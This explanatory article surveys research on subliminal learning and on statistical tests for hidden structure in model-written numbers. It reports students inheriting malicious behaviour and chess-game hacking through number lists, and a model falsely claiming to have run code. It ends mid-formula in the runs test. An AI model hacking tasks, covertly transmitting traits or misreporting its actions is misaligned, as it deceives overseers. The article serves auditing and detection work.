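# Detecting hidden statistical structure in numbers generated by language models

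## The problem and the statistical terms it needs

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one language model to another through data that never mentions the trait. In the best-known case, a model instructed to love owls writes lists of three-digit numbers, and a second model trained on those lists names the owl as its favourite animal far more often than it did before training. The lists look like noise to a human reader. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, a practice called distillation, so it matters whether statistical methods could find traces of the trait in such data.

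### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in April 2026. They gave an ordinary chat model a system prompt, the standing instruction that a model reads before the user's request, telling it to love owls. This copy of the model is the teacher. Later replications used prompts such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."

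The teacher then answers thousands of requests that have nothing to do with animals. In a typical request from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the teacher receives the numbers 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and must reply with at most ten more values, each of at most three digits, and no other text. The paper's owl teacher replied with a list beginning 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.

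To make the student, the researchers take a fresh copy of the model they started from, without the owl instruction, and fine-tune it on the surviving requests and replies. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that it gives the teacher's replies a higher probability. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal, in fifty different phrasings, and count the answers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, and Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, have since repeated the experiment on open-weight models with 10,000 examples each.

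Cloud and colleagues compared that count with two baselines, the starting model and a student trained on numbers that the starting model wrote without a system prompt. The student baseline is more informative, because training on thousands of lists of digits might by itself change a model's answers about animals. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press summary of the published paper, gives the rates for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

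Besides the harmless owl trait, the researchers tested misalignment, using a teacher model that gives malicious answers. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students of such teachers gave unethical and dangerous answers more often, even though the researchers had deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The students could not have learned from those numbers, but Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that other related references had got past the filter. Cloud replied partly by citing the team's failed attempts to detect the trait in the numbers, even with the model that generated them.

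### When the trait transfers

The student and teacher normally have to start from the same model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed a preference on to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the weights). The abstract of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore widens the condition to "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models". Even this wider condition may be slightly too strict, since Feng and colleagues found weak transfer across base models.

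Cloud and colleagues gave this condition some theoretical support by proving that if the student has the teacher's starting weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. Blank and colleagues propose that the owl instruction affects the teacher much like adding one fixed vector to its internal activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. In their account, a different model represents its concepts along different directions, so training on the same numbers does not push it towards owls. The account also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. In Qwen2.5, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the untrained model's preferences, and students did not pick up preferences for those animals either. In the comments under the forum post *Subliminal Learning*, the researchers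 say they also could not get "wealth seeking" to transfer.

How the student trains matters as well, and on this the papers of 2026 disagree. Most experiments on open-weight models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices B and A beside it, so that the model runs with

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can take, and α scales its size. Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose and then fell as r grew, and that it disappeared under full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is an artifact of LoRA and is fragile because it usually also needs the same system prompt in training and testing. They trained one student model at rank 8 on numbers from a teacher model with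 a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

Feng and colleagues later overturned the conclusion about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had compared all ranks at a single learning rate (the size of the training steps), but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the rise and fall disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred best. They also found that full fine-tuning needed more distinct lists. With 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while a student with a rank-1 adapter named it 87% of the time. With 500,000 distinct lists, full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly too. Repeating a small file many times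 did not have the same effect. The point about system prompts still stands, because Feng and colleagues used the model's default prompt in both training and testing and so did not test it.

Both students trained on the same lists, yet their figures were 3% and 87%. A mark in a file does not always change the student trained on it, so a student that stays indifferent to cats gives an auditor only weak evidence that the file carries no mark.

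### Tokens and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text from a fixed vocabulary: a word, part of a word, a comma, a digit or, in some models, a whole three-digit number. At each position the model computes a score zᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The software then draws the next token at random with these probabilities, where T is the sampling temperature. At T = 1, the draws follow the model's own probabilities. Lower values concentrate the draws on the most likely tokens, and near zero the software almost always draws the top one. Very high values make all tokens nearly equally likely.

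Any trace a trait leaves in the numbers has to pass through the sampling step. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, while a preference for eagles transferred best at a higher temperature. Temperature also changes the numbers in ways unrelated to any trait, so two files generated by the same teacher at different temperatures will have different statistics.

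### The statistical terms, with one coin

The null hypothesis is the claim that a statistical test tries to reject. If someone flips a coin ten times and gets nine heads, the null hypothesis is that the coin is fair and its flips are independent. NIST's *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, a manual from the US standards agency for checking generators used in cryptography, treats such a coin as the ideal generator.

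The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. Ten flips of a fair coin can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences, and 22 of them contain 0, 1, 9 or 10 heads, so the p-value for nine heads in ten flips is 22/1,024, or about 0.021. A tester who decides beforehand to call a coin unfair if it gives any of those four counts will wrongly reject 2.1% of fair coins, which is the test's false-positive rate. NIST mostly uses a threshold of 0.01, at which one perfectly random sequence in a hundred fails.

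Power is the probability that the test detects a departure of a stated size. If a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, the ten-flip rule detects the bias only about 5% of the time. With 100 flips and a cut-off that keeps the false-positive rate at 2.1% (38 heads or fewer, 62 or more), the power is 38%, and with 1,000 flips it exceeds 99.9%. But if the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the power with 1,000 flips is only about 5%. A report that a test found nothing is therefore meaningful only if we know how large an effect the test could have found.

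A p-value of 0.021 does not mean that there is a 2.1% chance the coin is fair. The American Statistical Association warned in a statement covered in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true. If a drawer holds 999 fair coins and one bent to land heads 60% of the time, flipping each coin 100 times flags about 21 fair coins at that threshold and has a 38% chance of flagging the bent one, so nearly every flagged coin is fair. The Psychonomic Society's *The American Statistical Association statement on p-values* calls it bad science to check whether p is below 0.05 and then declare the null hypothesis false. NIST's manual also misinterprets p-values when it treats a sequence with a p-value of at least 0.01 as random "with a confidence of 99%", since no p-value can support that conclusion.

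Some methods return a score instead of a verdict, and the AUC (area under the curve) is the usual summary of how well they perform. If a coin's score is its number of heads in ten flips, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bent coin scores higher than a randomly chosen fair one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5. For a bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the AUC is about 0.67 with ten flips per coin and 0.92 with 100. An AUC of 0.67 is of little use for judging a single coin, but it may be ample for judging a sack of a thousand coins that are either all bent or all fair, and a file of number lists is more like the sack.

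Running many tests produces false alarms. If you test 100 fair coins at a threshold of 0.01, on average one will fail, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The same happens when you run many tests on one file. NIST's suite contains 15 kinds of test, and if their results were independent, 14% of perfectly random sequences would fail at least one at that threshold. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which for 100 tests gives 0.0001. The lower threshold reduces power. Ten flips, for example, can never reach 0.0001, because even ten heads in a row have a p-value of 0.002.

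### Three questions about a file

An auditor may want to know whether the numbers in a suspect file are non-random, whether they differ from control data, or whether they carry a particular trait T, such as a fondness for owls. Control data are numbers that the same model, without the trait, wrote in response to the same requests. Each question has its own null hypothesis, and rejecting one does not answer the other two questions.

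Language models produce non-random numbers even when nobody has planted a trait in them. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, none with a planted trait, for 1,000 samples from each of 15 standard probability distributions. When a model wrote all the samples in one reply, the median pass rate was 7%. When each sample came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. Successive outputs are not independent either. *FLIPS* (2026), which uses model-written bits to identify their source, treats the dependence of each bit on earlier ones as a general property of language models. Showing that a model's output is non-random therefore does not show that anyone tampered with the model, just as proving a coin unfair does not show tampering if every coin from the same mint lands heads 53% of the time.

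Passing the tests would not show that the file is free of hidden structure either. Each test checks for one kind of pattern, and NIST acknowledges that no finite set of tests is complete. A teacher's numbers could even be perfectly uniform when pooled, while its replies to particular requests differ from the unmodified model's.

Comparing the file with control data accounts for the model's general bias, but it also picks up every other difference between the two files, whatever the cause. The published owl experiments provide an example. The forum post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, an earlier version of the work by Feng and colleagues, points out that the number lists Blank and colleagues released came from roughly 30,000 requests that all used the same random seed, the starting value for the random draws. As a result, the first number of each reply has an entropy of 6.7 bits,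 as varied as a draw from about 100 equally likely values. Freshly generated lists reach 9.6 bits, equivalent to nearly 800 values. Any sensible test would immediately tell the released lists from the fresh ones, but it would be detecting the shared seed and not a preference for cats.

To attribute a difference to trait T, the auditor needs controls that share everything except T. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, show what this involves. They steered a teacher, by adding a vector to its activations, towards cheating in a chess game against a computer, and had it write number lists. Students then tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, against 10.9% for the untrained model. Any steering might disturb a teacher's numbers, so they also trained students on lists from teachers steered with random vectors, and from an unsteered one. Those students hacked in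 at most 7.3% of episodes. (All the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest tokens at each position, which is more information than a file of bare numbers holds.)

Even a change in a student's behaviour can suggest the wrong trait. In the original experiment, researchers noted that a model trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher may also come to like other birds more. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which maps transfer among 30 colour preferences in Qwen2.5, finds that a teacher's numbers can raise the probability of another trait more than the probability of the teacher's own. Even when the student's behaviour points to the right animal, it may not show whether the teacher loved or hated it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students named the owl as their favourite in 9% of answers when their teacher loved owls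 and in 0% when it hated them. Yet the students of the owl-hating teacher also gave "owl" a higher probability than the untrained model did.

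## How numbers written by language models differ from random ones

To detect a trait in a file of numbers, an auditor first has to know what the same model writes without the trait. How those numbers differ from random ones depends on how the model is prompted. A model asked for one number per request keeps returning the same few. If it writes a long list in one reply, the numbers are spread much more evenly, but each one depends on those before it. The owl files combine the two situations because they consist of many short lists, each written in reply to a separate request.

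### One number per request

Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for a random number between 1 and 5, between 1 and 10, and between 1 and 100. The study used seven languages and six temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, with 100 calls for each combination and 75,600 calls in all. The models usually answered 3 when the range was 1–5 and 7 when it was 1–10. GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in about 80% of their 1–10 calls. The common answers for 1–100 were 37, 42, 47 and 73.

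The number a model gives depends partly on the language of the request. At temperature 2.0, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in every English call, 57% of French calls and 34% of Japanese calls. Llama 3.1 answered 8 most often in Chinese and Russian. Temperature had a large effect on some models and almost none on others. At 0.1, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini could return the same number in all 100 calls on the 1–100 range, while Mistral's answers hardly changed between the lowest and highest settings. Making more calls added little variety. GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0.8 produced 8 different numbers in 100 calls and 10 in 1,000.

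GPT-4o's answers are just as concentrated on a few numbers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that, in 200 calls at temperature 1, the model answered 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100 with 42, and 97% of requests for a number from 1 to 10 with 7. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. For five other model families, the most common answers between 1 and 100 were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

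Counting answers gives only an estimate of the model's preferences, and with 100 calls a rough one. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probabilities directly for 18 families of open-weight models, none above 8 billion parameters. The probability of an answer n is a sum over the ways v of spelling it (with or without a leading space):

P(n) = Σᵥ P(v | request) × P(stop | request, v).

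The second factor is the probability that the model ends its answer there. Without it, the probability of "1" would include the probabilities of all other answers that begin with a 1, such as 17.

Ansari compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to answer requests. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, the median tuned model gave multiples of 10 essentially none of the probability they would have in a fair draw. Other multiples of 5 got 16% of their fair share, and the endpoints 1 and 100 got almost none, so a file of numbers from such a model that contains no round ones is not unusual. Among the remaining numbers, excluding each model's favourite, odd ones were about twice as likely as even ones. The most common favourite was 42, which came first in 13 of the 33 combinations of model and prompt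 format, followed by 73 in 6. Ansari presents 42 as a new finding, but Coronado-Blázquez had already listed it among the popular choices.

A provider can cause repetition by storing a model's earlier answers and sending them again. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) could not rule this out when its requests for six numbers out of 49 often returned the same few tickets. The same uncertainty applies to control data that an auditor collects through a commercial interface.

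### The chi-square test on 1,000 picks

The standard test for such picks compares how often each number appeared with how often a uniform draw would produce it. With observed counts Oᵢ and expected counts Eᵢ, the statistic is

χ² = Σᵢ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 separate requests for a number from 1 to 100. The number 42 makes up 100 of the answers, and the other 99 numbers share the remaining 900 evenly. Uniform random draws would produce each number about 10 times. The number 42 therefore contributes (100 − 10)²/10 = 810 to the χ² statistic. Each of the other numbers appears 9.09 times and contributes 0.083, for a combined 8.2, so χ² is about 818. In a real sample, the other 99 counts would also vary by chance, adding roughly 89 to χ².

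If the null hypothesis is true, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 99 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of categories because the counts must add up to 1,000. The statistic would then have a mean of 99 and exceed 134.6 only 1% of the time. A value of 818 has a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Real models fail by similar margins on much less data. For the 1–5 range, Coronado-Blázquez's best result across all configurations had a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ from 100 calls.

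The test is much weaker against a mild favourite. If one number takes 2% of the answers, twice its fair share, a chi-square test on 1,000 picks at the 0.01 threshold detects it only about 6% of the time. This is because chi-square is an omnibus test, one that looks for any difference at all, and chance variation in the other 99 counts usually hides the excess in one. An auditor who named the number in advance and counted only that one would be using a targeted test, which looks for a difference specified beforehand, and would detect the excess about 60% of the time.

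The approximation also needs enough data. By a common rule of thumb, the expected count in each category should be at least five, which means 500 picks for 1–100 and 5,000 for three-digit values from 000 to 999. The picks must be independent too, which is nearly true of picks from separate requests but not of numbers within one reply.

### Many numbers in one reply

Hopkins, Renda and Carbin studied whole sequences in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (2023), one of the first papers on the question, and found that models did not produce the uniform distribution they were asked for. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, used a psychology task in which people dictate digits from 0 to 9 in as random an order as they can. GPT-3.5 produced 10,000 such sequences, about 300 digits long on average. The digits appeared almost equally often, ranging from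 9.9% of the total for 9 to 10.3% for 2, but their order was not as close to random.

| Share of neighbouring pairs | Random digits | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit twice | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.001 |
| Next digit one higher | 0.090 | 0.154 | 0.063 |
| Next digit one lower | 0.090 | 0.169 | 0.078 |

People repeat a digit twice in a row a little less often than chance would produce, and GPT-3.5 hardly ever did. A random string of 100 digits has no such repeats only about three times in 100,000, so one string of that length from GPT-3.5 would usually be enough to reveal the pattern, even though its digit counts look fine.

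If the teacher also avoids repeats, the owl files would show it. Ten random values from 000 to 999 have a 4.4% chance of including a repeat, so 10,000 random ten-number replies should include about 440 with a repeated value. A model that avoids repeats would write close to none. The control data would lack them too, so their absence would not be evidence of a preference for owls.

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) examined the dependence more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for one digit at a time and including its earlier answers in each new request. When the request included the full history, the digits were close to uniform, but each one tended to lie away from the previous ten or so. When it included only the last digit, the results were much worse, and the correlation between answers changed sign at every step, as if the model were alternating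 between two groups of digits. A model apparently needs its earlier answers in the request to even out its counts, and evening them out makes each digit depend on the ones before it.

Jang and colleagues measured how much closer a model gets to target probabilities when it writes its draws in one reply instead of separately. They used total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. Over five small tasks, such as flipping a fair coin or choosing among five options, GPT-4o's separate answers were 0.52 from the target on average. When it listed example draws in one reply, the distance fell to 0.03.

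A chi-square test on the counts can miss structure in a list whose counts are close to uniform. If a model wrote the numbers from 1 to 100 in shuffled order ten times, every count would equal its expected value and χ² would be zero, yet the last number of every hundred would be completely predictable from the 99 before it. An auditor who tests long lists therefore has to check pairs and longer patterns as well as counts.

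### Numbers from a named distribution

Some requests specify the distribution, for instance a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Zhao and colleagues used such requests to obtain the 7% median pass rate for single replies. They tested models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, all at temperature 1, on distributions ranging from uniform and Gaussian to heavy-tailed ones such as the Cauchy.

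The study used the chi-square test for discrete distributions and the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the model's numbers with 1,000 numbers from standard statistical software. It measures the largest gap between the two sets in the share of numbers below any given value. With 1,000 numbers in each set and a threshold of 0.01, a gap of about 7.3 percentage points is enough to fail. A model can be several points off and still pass, which makes the low pass rates more striking. GPT-4o did best, passing 6 of 15 tests when it wrote all its samples in one reply. When each sample was requested separately, only one of 165 attempts passed, which was Llama 4 Scout's simulation of a coin weighted 70 to 30.

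They also reported the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the model's samples would have to move to match the reference samples. For uniform numbers between 0 and 1, the best single replies scored about 0.01, while most models scored between 0.15 and 0.20 with separate requests. A model that answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25, so those models scored closer to a constant answer than to a uniform draw.

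Two of the paper's other conclusions are less well supported. Zhao and colleagues say that quality falls steadily as distributions become more complex, but the pass rate for single replies was lowest on the middle group. The models together passed 11 of 33 tests on the simplest distributions, 1 of 44 on the middle group and 6 of 88 on the most complex. The Wasserstein distances do rise with complexity, but part of the rise comes from scale, because wider distributions produce larger distances for the same relative error. Zhao and colleagues also found that distances grew with the number of samples. This is plausible in a single long reply, where errors can build up. The slower rise they report for separate requests is hard to explain, because the expected distance cannot grow with the sample size if the calls are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

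Gu and colleagues confirmed the main result with 1,024 separate calls per distribution. Gemini 3.0 Pro did better on the Gaussian than the other three models they tested, but its p-value was still about 10⁻⁴². The order of the options also affected the choices. When asked to choose uniformly from left, right, up, down and fire, a model chose "up" most often, but when the list began with "up" and "down", it chose "left" and "right" most often. Reordering the options could therefore make control data misleading.

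### Where the biases come from

Temperature is the easiest cause to check. Low temperature can turn a mild preference into an overwhelming one, but it does not create the preference. Suppose each number is one token and a model at T = 1 gives 42 a probability of 10%, with the rest spread evenly over the other 99 numbers, as in the chi-square example. The sampling formula then gives 42 a probability of 55% at T = 0.5 and 3.2% at T = 2. Ansari found the favourites in the models' own probabilities at T = 1. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10, but the samples still failed, and the models increasingly broke the requested format. Jang and colleagues found that for some requests GPT-4o's top answer led the second by more than 14 nats (units of natural logarithm). Turning a lead of 14 nats into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at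 most 2.

The strongest evidence concerns post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. All 15 pairs that Ansari could compare became less uniform after instruction tuning. In the most extreme case, Google's Gemma 3 4B, the distance from uniform on the range 1–30 rose from 0.135 to 0.966, with practically all the probability on 17. Jang and colleagues followed OLMo-2, an open model, through its successive stages and saw the average distance from the requested distributions grow at each one:

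- 0.236 for the base model
- 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning on example answers
- 0.411 after training on preferences between answers
- 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Some other difference between the two finished models could explain the result, so Jang and colleagues also changed the weights gradually. They multiplied the difference between the tuned and base weights by a factor α and added it to the base model, keeping the prompt fixed. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 at α = 0 to 0.459 at α = 1, and to 0.519 at α = 1.25, where the weight change is larger than in the released model. A version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had trained further on code and other text, but not on instructions, did about as well as the base model. Together, these results are good evidence that instruction tuning causes much of the concentration, at least in models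 of this size.

They do not explain why a model settles on 42 or 17 in particular, and the base model's preferences are of little help in predicting the choice. Before tuning, Qwen3 1.7B gave 17 more than five times the probability it would have under a uniform distribution over 1–30. After tuning, it gave 17 almost no probability and put 99% on 15.

Coronado-Blázquez attributes models' favourite numbers to human habits in the training text. The only evidence for this is that people favour similar numbers. In figures that Ansari cites from the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit. An informal online survey of 200,000 people, which Coronado-Blázquez cites, found that they favoured 7, 37, 73 and 77 and seldom chose multiples of 10. However, some details do not fit. The base models in Ansari's study produced multiples of 10 about as often as chance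 would predict, although they were trained on human writing. People count up and down more often than chance when they dictate digits, but GPT-3.5 did so less often.

Ansari suggests that the habits may instead come from post-training data. It seems possible to test this with OLMo-2, one of the measured models, by searching its post-training data for people picking numbers. Ansari says the idea can't be tested because none of the measured models has public post-training data, but Jang and colleagues note that OLMo-2's developers have released the full pipeline.

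Another bias comes from how often each digit occurs in ordinary text. Benford's law says that in many real collections of numbers the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew among the digits in OLMo's training text. They gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic problem, chosen so that every digit was equally common in the correct answers. The models wrote too many small digits, and the skew was stronger at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer.

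Shao and colleagues traced part of this to individual neurons. When they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, its share of Llama 2 7B's output on one task fell from 16.3% to 11.2%. This tested the neurons' role experimentally, but the link to the training text is only a correlation, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody retrained a model on text with balanced digits.

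The skew also appeared in calculations, but it does not carry over to requests for random numbers. Coronado-Blázquez found that models almost never chose 1, which would be the most common choice if digit frequency decided the answer. An auditor therefore has no reason to expect a trait-free list of "random" numbers to follow Benford's law, or to treat a departure from it as suspicious.

Tokenisation, the way a model cuts text into tokens, is the least tested explanation. Llama 3.1 can write a number of several digits as one token, whereas a model that writes one digit per token writes 42 in two steps, first the 4 and then the 2. Temperature then acts on each step separately, and a preference for 4 as a first digit makes every number in the forties more likely. It is reasonable to expect the two designs to produce different biases. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models with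 different tokenisers, which would be necessary to show that tokenisation causes the difference.

Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, proposes a more general limit: a model's next-token probabilities stay far from uniform whatever the prompt. The measure, entropic deviation, is

ED = 1 − H(p)/log V,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of the model's probabilities. ED is 0 if all tokens are equally likely and 1 if a single token has all the probability. Over 31,200 generated texts, three large transformer models averaged about 0.34 on meaningful prompts such as news articles and about 0.30 on empty or meaningless ones. Explicit instructions to be random gave 0.31. Temperature made almost no difference, except in Mamba2, a model with a different architecture.

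Even if these figures are right, they are weak evidence about lists of numbers, because ED compares the model with a uniform draw from the whole vocabulary, including words. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a model that chose uniformly among 1,000 three-digit tokens would score 0.41.

The figures may also be wrong. Hryszko reports that ED within a text had a standard deviation of 0.44 for transformers. A quantity that lies between 0 and 1 and averages about 0.3 cannot have a standard deviation above roughly 0.47, and it gets that close only if nearly all its values are near 0 or 1. Most positions would then have almost equal probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which is not credible for a model writing a news article. An error in the recorded probabilities seems more likely, and would also explain why temperature hardly mattered, since temperature changes neither a flat distribution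 nor one with all its weight on a single token.

### Newer models, and models that run code

The bias has persisted as models have improved. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to act as a security patrol and choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each inspected their least-favoured server about 0.1% of the time instead of 25%. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), most models asked for an integer from −10 to 10 favoured ±3 and ±7. GPT-5.1 gave moderately varied answers. Kimi K2.5 gave varied answers in English but the same answer every time in Chinese, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept returning the same PIN. Because results differ this much between models and languages, an auditor cannot use one model's baseline for another.

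If a model runs code to call Python's random-number function and copies out the result, the favourites, the missing round numbers and the missing repeats should all disappear. The model still chooses the range, the quantity and sometimes the generator's seed, and a fixed seed yields the same list every time. But because the values no longer come from the model's own token probabilities, a trait could enter the file only if the model selected or edited the output.

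An auditor needs the execution log to tell whether a model's numbers came from running code, because the model's output is unreliable evidence of this. The copy of DeepSeek-R1 that Coronado-Blázquez tested could not run code. Even so, its reasoning contained a Python function in more than 60% of samples, and many of those included a false statement that the function had been run, along with a number as the result. Gu and colleagues found that strong models can work through a simple pseudorandom number generator step by step without running code if the request supplies the generator's code and a seed, but this takes far too much computation for repeated draws.

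## Running a randomness test battery on model output

A randomness battery is a fixed set of tests that compares a stream of bits (zeros and ones) or numbers with ideal random output. Engineers wrote the well-known batteries to check random number generators, which can usually supply as much data as the tester wants. A file of model-written numbers is small by comparison. A typical owl file contains 10,000 replies of ten numbers each, for a total of 100,000 numbers, or a million bits at ten bits per number.

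### The four batteries

The simplest of NIST's 15 tests for cryptographic generators require only 100 bits, but the most demanding require a million. Some tests have many versions. One is run separately for each of 148 nine-bit patterns, and NIST counted 161 tests in all when it studied how much they overlap. An auditor who runs them all should correct the significance threshold for 161 tests rather than 15.

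NIST no longer supports using the suite to assess cryptographic generators, its original purpose. In April 2022, NIST announced its decision to revise the manual to reject that use and to address technical suggestions such as support for shorter sequences (NIST, 2022). Drafting had not yet started. In June 2026, the review table on NIST's website still listed that decision as the latest step, and the 2010 manual remains the current version.

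The manual and its software also contain mistakes. Riesinger and Fuß (2025) found imprecise constants, wrong worked examples and bugs in the code. The manual gives the first p-value of its serial-test example as 0.9057 in the calculation and 0.8088 in the conclusion, and a hand calculation shows that only the second is right. *On pseudorandom number generators* (2020) concludes from an experiment that the software is inadequate for testing generators.

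Brown's *Dieharder*, from Duke University's physics department, has about 30 kinds of test, including George Marsaglia's older Diehard battery and some of NIST's tests. It accepts both text files and raw bits, according to ManKier's *Package dieharder*. Marsaglia's program needed a file of 10 to 12 million bytes, at least 80 times the size of the owl file. Dieharder collects 100 p-values per test by default, according to Debian's manual page. When a file runs out, the program rewinds it and reuses the same numbers, so the p-values are no longer independent. Dieharder prints the number of rewinds, which an auditor should check first. In Ubuntu's copy of the manual page, the developers warn that some of the tests are still bad and that the program's assessments may be wrong.

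TestU01 is a software library for testing random number generators. It has three main batteries of increasing severity, called SmallCrush, Crush and BigCrush. Crush runs 96 tests on about 2³⁵ (34 billion) numbers, and BigCrush runs 106 tests on about 2³⁸ (275 billion) (L'Ecuyer and Simard, *TestU01*, 2007). Samples this large expose very small defects. The Mersenne Twister, which Python uses to generate random numbers, passes SmallCrush but fails two tests in each of the larger batteries.

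Even SmallCrush needs far more numbers than an owl file contains. Its 10 tests use just under 51,320,000 numbers, and some assume at least 30 bits of resolution, according to *Module TestU01.Bbattery*, the documentation for the OCaml version. A three-digit number provides just under 10 bits, so joining three gives 29.9 bits, which is still slightly too few, and generating 51 million such triples would take more than 15 million replies.

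TestU01 also includes Rabbit, a battery for finite files of 500 bits or more that adjusts each test to the amount of data. It is the best fit for an owl file. The OCaml documentation lists 26 tests, while L'Ecuyer and Simard count 38, probably because some tests produce several results. Every test starts from the beginning of the file, so these results are not independent either.

PractRand tests a stream at lengths that double each time, and it adds tests as the data grow. A log from Apache Commons, a Java software project, shows 6 results at one kilobyte. In John D. Cook's *Testing RNGs with PractRand* (2017), a run on a good generator gave 159 results at 256 megabytes and 329 at 16 terabytes, a length it took almost three days to reach. At 128 megabytes, the program had marked one of 148 results as unusual, with a p-value of 0.0016. One such value among that many results is unremarkable,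 and no anomaly appeared at the next doubling. An owl file of 125,000 bytes would be long enough for PractRand to test up to 64 kilobytes.

| Battery | Tests | Data |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-22 | 15 | 100 to 1,000,000 bits per stream, depending on the test |
| Dieharder | about 30 | varies; 10–12 million bytes for the original Diehard |
| SmallCrush | 10 | 51 million numbers |
| Crush | 96 | 34 billion numbers |
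| BigCrush | 106 | 275 billion numbers |
| Rabbit | 26 | 500 bits or more |
| PractRand | grows with the data | 1 kilobyte to many terabytes |

### Four tests on the digits of π

NIST illustrates several of its tests with the first 100 binary digits of π, which contain 42 ones and 58 zeros. The sample is too short for some of the tests, but it shows the arithmetic.

The frequency test asks whether ones and zeros are equally common. It counts each one as +1 and each zero as −1, adds them up to get Sₙ, and computes

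s = |Sₙ| / √n,  p = erfc(s/√2).

erfc(s/√2) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies at least s from zero in either direction. For π, Sₙ = 42 − 58 = −16, so s = 1.6 and p = 0.11, and the digits pass. A model's numbers would fail if too many fell in one part of the range, which affects the leading bits, or if too many were odd, which affects the last bit. If odd numbers were twice as common as even ones, the last bits of 100 numbers would usually fail.

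The runs test asks whether the stream switches between zeros and ones too often or too seldom. A run is an unbroken stretch of identical bits. If V is the number of runs and π̂ the share of ones, then

p = erfc( |V − 2nπ̂(1 − π̂)| / (2√(2n) π̂(1 − π̂)) ).

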